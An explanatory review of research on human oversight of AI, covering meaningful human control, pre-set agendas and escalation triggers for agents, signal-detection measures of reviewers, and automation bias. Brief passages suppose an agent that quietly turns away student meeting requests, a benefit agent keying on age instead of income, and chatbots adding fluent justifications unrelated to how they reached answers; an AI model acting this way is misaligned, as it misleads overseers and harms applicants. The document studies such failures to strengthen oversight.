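Each loss alone is enough to prevent intervention, but the remedies differ. More training would not help a caseworker who lacks time, and an extra stop button would not help one who sees only the letter. When time is short, the office could use software to pick out the letters most likely to be wrong, as Sterz and colleagues also suggest. If the 36 letters she checks included six of the day's nine wrong ones, she would catch those six. But she would then depend on a second system, and she would have no time to find the errors it missed.

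### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A common proposal was to require an operator somewhere in the events leading to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports the criticism that this requirement is too loose, because the operator may have little information, little time and a display that favours one answer. The caseworker with a quota has similar difficulties.

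Scholars and policymakers widely supported "meaningful" control but lacked a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based one on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process include machines, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

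Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did. One program told wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone noticed that it was relying on the snow in the wolf pictures. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A benefit agent could have the same fault. If nearly all past applicants who qualified were over 70, it might approve older applicants and refuse younger ones without responding to income at all. Most of its letters could still be right, so a caseworker with a working stop button might see no reason to press it.

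Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the software firm's engineers know that the agent misreads the new application form but regard the letters as the city's business, while the head of the office accepts responsibility for the letters but thinks the agent reads every form correctly. Tracing then fails because nobody both knows about the misreading and accepts responsibility for the letters.

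Having someone ready to press a stop button is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful control of a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if the city gives it a separate lane. They disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they also reject the view that following existing military procedures is enough, because a commander can follow those procedures and still misunderstand the weapon.

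Both conditions can still hold if the caseworker loses her time, information or authority. If the agent responds to income and the head of the office understands it, they could hold even on a day when the caseworker reads nothing. But if the agent responds to age, only her checks respond to income, and the quota removes most of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable, so somebody has to find out whether the agent responds to income or age, for example by giving it applications from poor 30-year-olds and rich 80-year-olds.

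### What to settle before an agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of tracking to agents. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. If she approves every action, she might as well do the work herself. If she reviews only overall patterns afterwards, she may learn of a harm too late to prevent it.

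Watching more closely would not entirely solve the problem. In one of their examples, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students asking for supervision. The group leader would object to this pattern, but she could have approved every refusal, because live oversight checks each action against its immediate reasons, and the harm here comes from the refusals combined.

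Baum and colleagues therefore want the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, to write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. A human assistant picks up much of this through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether the assistant sees why something matters. Such a conversation may not change how an agent behaves, so the principal has to make her commitments explicit. The agenda has four parts, which the benefit office might fill in as follows.

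| Part | What it settles | For the benefit letters |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Reach every household that qualifies; put accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may read income records; it may not contact relatives or send a refusal |
| Considerations | Values and norms for cases that the rules leave open | Occasional gifts from family should not cost a pensioner her grant |
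| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand over to a person | A new version of the form; conflicting income figures; a sharp rise in refusals |

In the earlier case, the caseworker signed forty wrong refusals after the city revised its form. A trigger for new forms would have stopped the agent the first time it met the revised one. But somebody has to think of that trigger, and Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete agenda in advance. The principal therefore inspects what the agent has done, looks for patterns and gaps, and revises the agenda before the next round. The scheme still includes live intervention when a trigger fires.

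For this, the software must be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, keep records that the principal can realistically read, and put her revisions into effect quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably do not meet these requirements. They would postpone high-risk uses if those uses cannot be overseen effectively without these capabilities.

An agenda still applies when a caseworker has a quota to meet, because the office wrote it before the day began. It still depends on time, information and authority, but at different points. If nobody has an afternoon to inspect the past month's letters, or the records are unreadable, the agenda goes out of date. If only the software firm can change the agent, the office may find a gap that it cannot close. Baum and colleagues also concede that agendas and inspection records can become a ritual that gives the illusion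 of control.

The case against live supervision is less compelling for benefit letters than for the group leader's correspondence, because each letter is a separate decision with an obvious moment for review. Fully checking all 180 letters would take 24 hours of work, which four caseworkers could do in a six-hour day, but the office has chosen not to pay for them. Even four careful caseworkers might miss a pattern spread across their separate piles, so the office would still have reason to inspect the letters as a group.

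### Do the overseer's motives matter?

Sterz and colleagues say that effective oversight depends partly on the overseer's motives, while Passi and Singh leave motives off their list of what an overseer needs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. Similarly, the head of the benefit office might instruct the agent to refuse eligible pensioners who rarely appeal. If she understands what the agent does and that she is answerable for it, the agent is under her control. But a caseworker who willingly signs those refusals is not an effective overseer by the standard of Sterz and colleagues.

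The accounts answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Meaningful human control is about whether people direct a system and can answer for it. Sterz and colleagues ask whether an overseer will reduce the risks, and her motives affect whether she will. Motives are hard to inspect, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, contains little about them. An employer can more easily change the pressures that shape them, for example by not rewarding caseworkers for the number of letters they sign.

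### A person's job or an organisation's?

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight for an individual. Their account allows for several people each being responsible, but for simplicity it leaves out the responsibility of a group as such. Baum and colleagues also assume a single human principal, and say their account does not yet cover an institution in that role. A benefit office with a caseworker, a supervisor, a head and a council therefore falls outside the cases either group worked out.

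Passi and Singh see oversight as a duty shared by the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They want deployers to specify in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or contest its output, and to count this work as part of those people's workload. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among at least three layers. In the benefit office, the caseworker would correct individual letters as they appear, someone else would study results over weeks and have the agent retrained, and a compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also distinguish whoever delegates authority to an agent, here the city, from the operator who approves or takes over its work, here the caseworker.

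The benefit office example partly supports the organisational view, because the caseworker did not choose the quota, the screen or the rule about rejected drafts, and however hard she works, she cannot extend her two minutes to eight. But someone in the organisation still has to notice a wrong letter, and when the work is divided, everyone may assume that someone else is checking. The tracing condition is a partial safeguard because it requires at least one person who both understands the agent and accepts being answerable for it. In this office, that should be someone with the power to change the quota.

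## How do researchers measure whether oversight works?

The benefit office can count the letters its caseworker signs, but the count does not show how many of the agent's mistakes she catches. Measuring that requires knowing which drafts were wrong and checking what she did with each. She can fail through overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong, or through underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A caseworker who distrusts the agent may still sign its bad letters to save time.

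Organisations often add a person in the hope that the person and the AI system will do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research covering many experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

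### A reviewer and 100 answers

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether applicants qualify for a grant, and gets 80 right. A reviewer checks all 100 answers. When she rejects an answer, it switches to the opposite one, which corrects the answer if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 76 | 14 (overreliance) |
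| Reviewer rejects | 4 (underreliance) | 6 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the reviewer misses 70% of the AI's errors. An office that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the review worked. The pair achieves complementarity only if it is more accurate than both the AI alone and the reviewer alone. It does so if she would have got 75% right without the AI, but if she would have got 88% right, the AI's answers made her worse.

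The number of approvals is even less informative. This reviewer approved 90 answers. Another could approve 90 by accepting all 80 right answers and ten of the 20 wrong ones, and so catch half the errors. A third could also approve 90 by rejecting ten right answers and accepting all 20 wrong ones.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The reviewer's results depend both on how well she can tell wrong answers from right ones and on how ready she is to reject anything at all. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair output. Here the "signal" is an error by the AI. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects (6 of 20, or 30%), and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that she rejects (4 of 80,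 or 5%). Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. For this reviewer, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1.

Suppose a reviewer finds some answers more suspicious than others. The right answers form one bell curve of suspicion, and the wrong answers form another, centred at a higher level. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the centres of two such curves, in standard deviations, assuming both are equally wide. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. When d′ is 1.1, the curves still overlap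 a great deal.

Response bias describes where on this scale she starts to reject. The usual measure is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is about 1.1 here, coincidentally the same as d′. Zero means no bias, and a positive value means she leans towards accepting. The sign is reversed in studies that count accepting good advice as the hit.

A second reviewer with the same d′ but no leaning would catch about 14 of the 20 errors, but she would also reject about 23 of the 80 right answers, and accuracy would fall to 71%. She would let through eight fewer errors than the first reviewer and reject 19 more right answers, so she is the better choice only if a missed error does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a rejected right answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. With a d′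 of 1.1 and one answer in five wrong, no degree of suspicion would lift accuracy above about 82%. Telling the first reviewer to be more sceptical would therefore not improve accuracy. She needs something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as more time or better records.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a study reporting only accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people need to make a judgement. The experiment asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. In a police investigation, this kind of shift could mean more false accusations at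 the same overall accuracy.

One limit of signal detection is that a low d′ does not show why someone misses errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between clues that the screen never showed and clues that the overseer overlooked or misread. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If a reviewer catches six of 20 errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If a reviewer catches none or all of the errors, z becomes infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to each count, but they advise estimating sensitivity over several tasks. The correction can mislead when there are few errors. For example, a reviewer who accepted all 100 answers would get a d′ of about 0.5 despite detecting nothing.

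### What each method can show

| Method | What it shows well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with planted errors | How many known errors people catch | Errors that the researchers did not think of |
| Simulated agent tasks | How people follow and judge a long series of actions | The pressures and consequences of real work |
| Interaction logs | What people opened, tested and changed, and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
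| Eye tracking and body sensors | Where people looked, and signs of effort or stress | What they concluded |
| Interviews | Why people check or skip checking | Errors they never noticed |
| Long field observation | Whether habits change over months of real work | How many errors passed, unless someone checks the output independently |

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) combined most of these methods, so the methods can be compared on the same people. In their main experiment, 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers distinguished perceived oversight (how carefully people thought they had checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to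 check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect).

These measures often disagreed. Participants who missed a silent defect were usually still confident in the code. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people use such scales differently. Logs can also be misleading. On tasks where participants fixed the silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not fix it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, so a manager who took keystrokes as a sign of diligence would draw the wrong conclusion.

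Eye tracking showed that, across all participants, people's eyes came to rest less often during tasks where they fixed the silent defect (147 times a minute) than during tasks where they missed it (167). But among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, eyes came to rest about seven times a minute more often during the task where they fixed the defect. An alarm based on the overall pattern could therefore go off when a person is checking well. The heart sensor in the participants' smart glasses gave readings too noisy to use. Readings from a watch did not distinguish success from failure, and mainly showed people calming down as the session went on.

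Researchers who use simulated agent tasks have to decide what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a web agent and tasks such as ordering a pizza or working out the savings from annual aquarium passes. Some users changed their minds partway through, so the researchers had to adjust the marking to each person's new goal. In a later study with 12 participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but accuracy barely improved, and people were more confident when they missed an error. The display would have seemed successful if the researchers had measured only speed and confidence. The group was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

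Interviews can reveal work that experiments leave out. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticise the experimental literature for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described oversight that begins before an agent starts work. Experiments that start with a finished output cannot capture this. The sample included 12 developers from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

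### Why is open-ended output harder to score?

Oversight is harder to measure when a system generates text than when it makes yes-or-no predictions. A reviewer can accept or reject a prediction, and later events may show whether it was right. A generated letter from a benefit office can reach the right decision but cite the wrong rule and omit the appeal deadline. A caseworker who corrects the rule but misses the omission has neither fully accepted nor rejected the letter. Researchers also cannot calculate a false-alarm rate, because it is unclear how many separate things she was right to leave alone. Oversight of chatbots is even harder to measure, because an early suggestion can shape the user's later questions. Some requests, such as those for relationship advice, may have no agreed right answer.

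Existing measures mostly assume a single decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked participants for their own answer, showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Asking for an answer first also distinguishes people who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. But the procedure is poorly suited to agents, because someone who has already written a report has little need for an agent to write it.

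Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the generated text people keep over a whole conversation, measured by words, sentences and topics. They would also record whether people open the sources. The amount of editing is a rough guide at best, because a caseworker can fix a wrong grant amount by changing one digit, or rewrite the whole letter in a kinder tone and leave the amount wrong. For questions without a right answer, they suggest counting it as overreliance when someone relied on the model and did not get the desired result. That definition would include a person who followed sensible career advice and had bad luck. Researchers would need many cases or a comparison group to separate poor judgement from chance.

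Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. They keep the signal-detection approach by planting errors in a draft and counting its statements. A model refused all five times they instructed it to state a falsehood, so they now use ordinary code to insert the errors after the model has replied. They also include true statements that sound surprising, because otherwise a candidate who challenged everything would do as well as one who could spot the errors.

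### Do the results carry over to real work?

In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. Such participants lose little if they make a mistake. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have received more checking. A caseworker whose mistake could leave a pensioner without heating has more reason to be careful, but she also has a quota to meet and a long day. These experiments could therefore understate or overstate how well she would oversee an AI system.

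Experiments with unrealistically high error rates probably make people look better at catching errors than they are. The coding agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment produced faulty code in four tasks out of six. When the researchers showed participants their results halfway through, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the rest more thoroughly. Real errors are usually rarer, and people miss rare things more often. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed fewer as the cells became more common. At one in ten, taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the misses,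 because most individuals were already more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

Most experiments are also short, and researchers cannot learn from an hour in a laboratory how months of good results affect a person's attention or skill. Simulated people are not yet a substitute for human participants. When Peh and colleagues had an AI play careless test-takers, it still mostly behaved carefully.

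The model a study evaluates may be out of date by the time the study appears. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor was released. Faster peer review would solve only part of this problem, because in most of the affected journal articles the model had already been superseded when the journal received the manuscript. Gringras (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in a similar literature draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

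An old study can still be right about what it measured. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends updating only the claims that depend on current models. In oversight research, these include estimates of the share of errors that people catch, because a new model makes different errors. People's tendency to miss rare errors does not depend on a particular model, and it matters more as models improve and errors become rarer.

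### Testing overseers on the job

Zhu and Cai argue that evaluations should measure whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it requires and whether the system recovers. They also want experiments on how supervision changes when people get tired or watch several agents at once.

An organisation can plant errors in everyday work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests deliberately changing the quality of AI advice to see whether people still follow it. If one in a hundred of the agent's drafts were wrong, the benefit office would have to check about 2,000 letters to find 20 natural errors, but it could plant 20 in a month. It would need to intercept every letter with a planted error that the caseworker signed. The drills might also improve her work. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues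 on a medical labelling platform, one image in five showed a cancerous cell. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images that came with feedback showed one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another measure, READY, which is how much of a system's output people must review to reach a chosen level of reliability. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its output and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs. The buyer would still have to test its own reviewers, because the benefit of review depends on whether they notice errors.

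Such tests are expensive, and regulators may prefer checklists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist can easily confirm that an overseer has been trained and has a stop button. Testing whether the overseer detects errors takes time and expertise, the results may not apply elsewhere, and the organisation may have to repeat the test when the system or the staff change. The paper suggests testing when a checklist gives no clear result. This is too lenient for high-stakes uses, because the reviewer who let 70% of the errors pass could have had both the training and the stop button.

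## Do people notice when AI output is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers were the first to describe it. Pilots in highly automated cockpits, for example, sometimes wait for an automatic warning instead of watching for trouble themselves. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A caseworker at the benefit office makes an error of commission if she signs a refusal recommended by the office's AI agent even though the payslip in the file shows that the applicant qualifies. She makes an error of omission if she never looks at a forged payslip because the agent failed to flag it.

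Doctors show the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a study of 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level.

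### Do explanations expose bad advice?

Researchers hoped that people would spot an AI system's mistakes more easily if it explained its answers, because an answer alone gives them little to check. In early studies, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better still. In one study, people sorted genuine from fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's explained advice. The AI alone reached 87%, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

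Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, of whom about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

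On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. With an explanation added, accuracy was 88%. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

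The book reviews were a partial exception, since people who saw explanations did better there when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes unaided, and after seeing a few they may have learned to discount the AI. The researchers also presented the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. In those cases, participants agreed with the AI less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

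### Making people think first

People may also not read explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways to make people think before accepting advice. They analysed the choices of 199 people who were asked to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

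In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, sometimes with a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs required participants to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs (d = 0.36, meaning the averages differed by 0.36 standard deviations). They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs (d = 0.66). But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm from bad advice.

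The forcing designs reduced overreliance without making people more accurate overall. Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. The forcing designs improved accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the advice was wrong, which alone would have raised the total by almost five points. The total rose by only one point, which implies that people did about five points worse when the advice was right. The AI alone would have been more accurate than any group.

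### Why the better partner often does best alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

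Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the same set-up was used to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone managed only 55%, and the two together reached 69%. As AI systems improve, they will be more accurate than people at more tasks, as they were with the hotel reviews.

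Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI and asked people to choose among fixed options. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract the numbers for a meta-analysis. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain.

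This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but this does not show that explanations help people notice errors. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

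### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experienced staff notice errors in real work. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to send for investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, which meant workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of the fault, the software sometimes read information in the records as zero and displayed the wrong score.

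*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Workers were about as likely to investigate calls that should have been labelled mandatory when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

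Agreeing with the recalculated score does not prove that a decision was right, because that score is also a prediction. But later visits to the families support the workers' judgement. In the 11-to-15 group, the social workers who visited offered services in more than half of the cases with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others.

Unlike many overseers, the workers heard the call and could look up the records that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave a score without an explanation. A list of the inputs might have revealed the fault, or it might have convinced workers that they did not need to open the records. The study examined past decisions, so it cannot separate these influences, but it does show that people can resist automation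 bias when they have good information of their own.

### Why are fluent text and working code hard to check?

A chatbot's answer and the argument for it usually come from the same model, so the argument is not an independent check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that chatbots add supporting details to their answers by default, probably because developers train them on people's preferences and people like detailed answers. These details may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Readers who lack the time or knowledge to check them may judge them by their fluency.

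A confident tone does not reliably show that an answer is correct. Earlier research cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty.

Using AI can also make people overconfident. Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant on questions whose intuitive answers are often wrong, and varied the assistant's accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that faulty advice made people less accurate than they were without AI, but consulting the assistant still made them more confident. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement.

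Reviewers can catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to catch than errors that appear in the note, such as a wrong dose. A reviewer can notice a missing allergy only by remembering that the patient mentioned it.

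Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, but a successful run only shows that the code works for the inputs they tried. In a survey of 116 developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 73.3% ran AI-written code and looked at the output, while 26.7% used unit tests, which check individual pieces of a program. Only a quarter read every line before running it. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases, although the survey relied on developers' accounts of their own habits.

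One proposed shortcut is to have the AI write assertions, short statements of what must be true of a program's result, so that programmers can review those instead of the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether such assertions were correct. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident in both cases. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, little more than half that of the reviewer who checked 100 answers about grants.

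The clue that something is wrong can be small, as in the paper's opening example. A program should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so if the list contains just 5 and 5, it rejects the correct answer, yes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the assertions in the experiment. Newer models have long since surpassed them, and current models' mistakes may be easier or harder to see.

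### Citations, explanations and expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly, which is partly why the figures for wrong answers are so low.

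| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Minutes spent when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Sources helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right, but removed most of the sources' benefit when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, sources with explanations would produce more correct answers overall than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. A company that judged its chatbot by average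 accuracy would then have reason to include explanations, even though users would miss more of the chatbot's mistakes.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% of the time if they had links but did not click. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole gap. The sources in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites other research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, so a chatbot with poor citations could leave its users worse off.

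People also gave the right answer more often when a wrong explanation contradicted itself (30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it did not). One such explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Even when there was a contradiction, about 70% agreed with the AI. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

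In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, comments describing the AI-written assertions did not help programmers overall. Programmers judged less accurately when the comment did not match the assertion than when it did. They were also more confident with a mismatched comment than with no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

An AI system could instead indicate when its answer is uncertain. In research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment cited there, people who saw a confidence score for each recommendation accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence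 was low. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. When the advice was wrong, average confidence was between 5.59 and 5.76 out of 7 in all three groups.

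An uncertainty cue is most useful when the person can do something about the uncertain case. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants could judge many of the beer reviews that the AI got wrong. A caseworker who sees "income uncertain" can call the applicant, but a patient who reads that a diagnosis is uncertain may have no way to resolve it.

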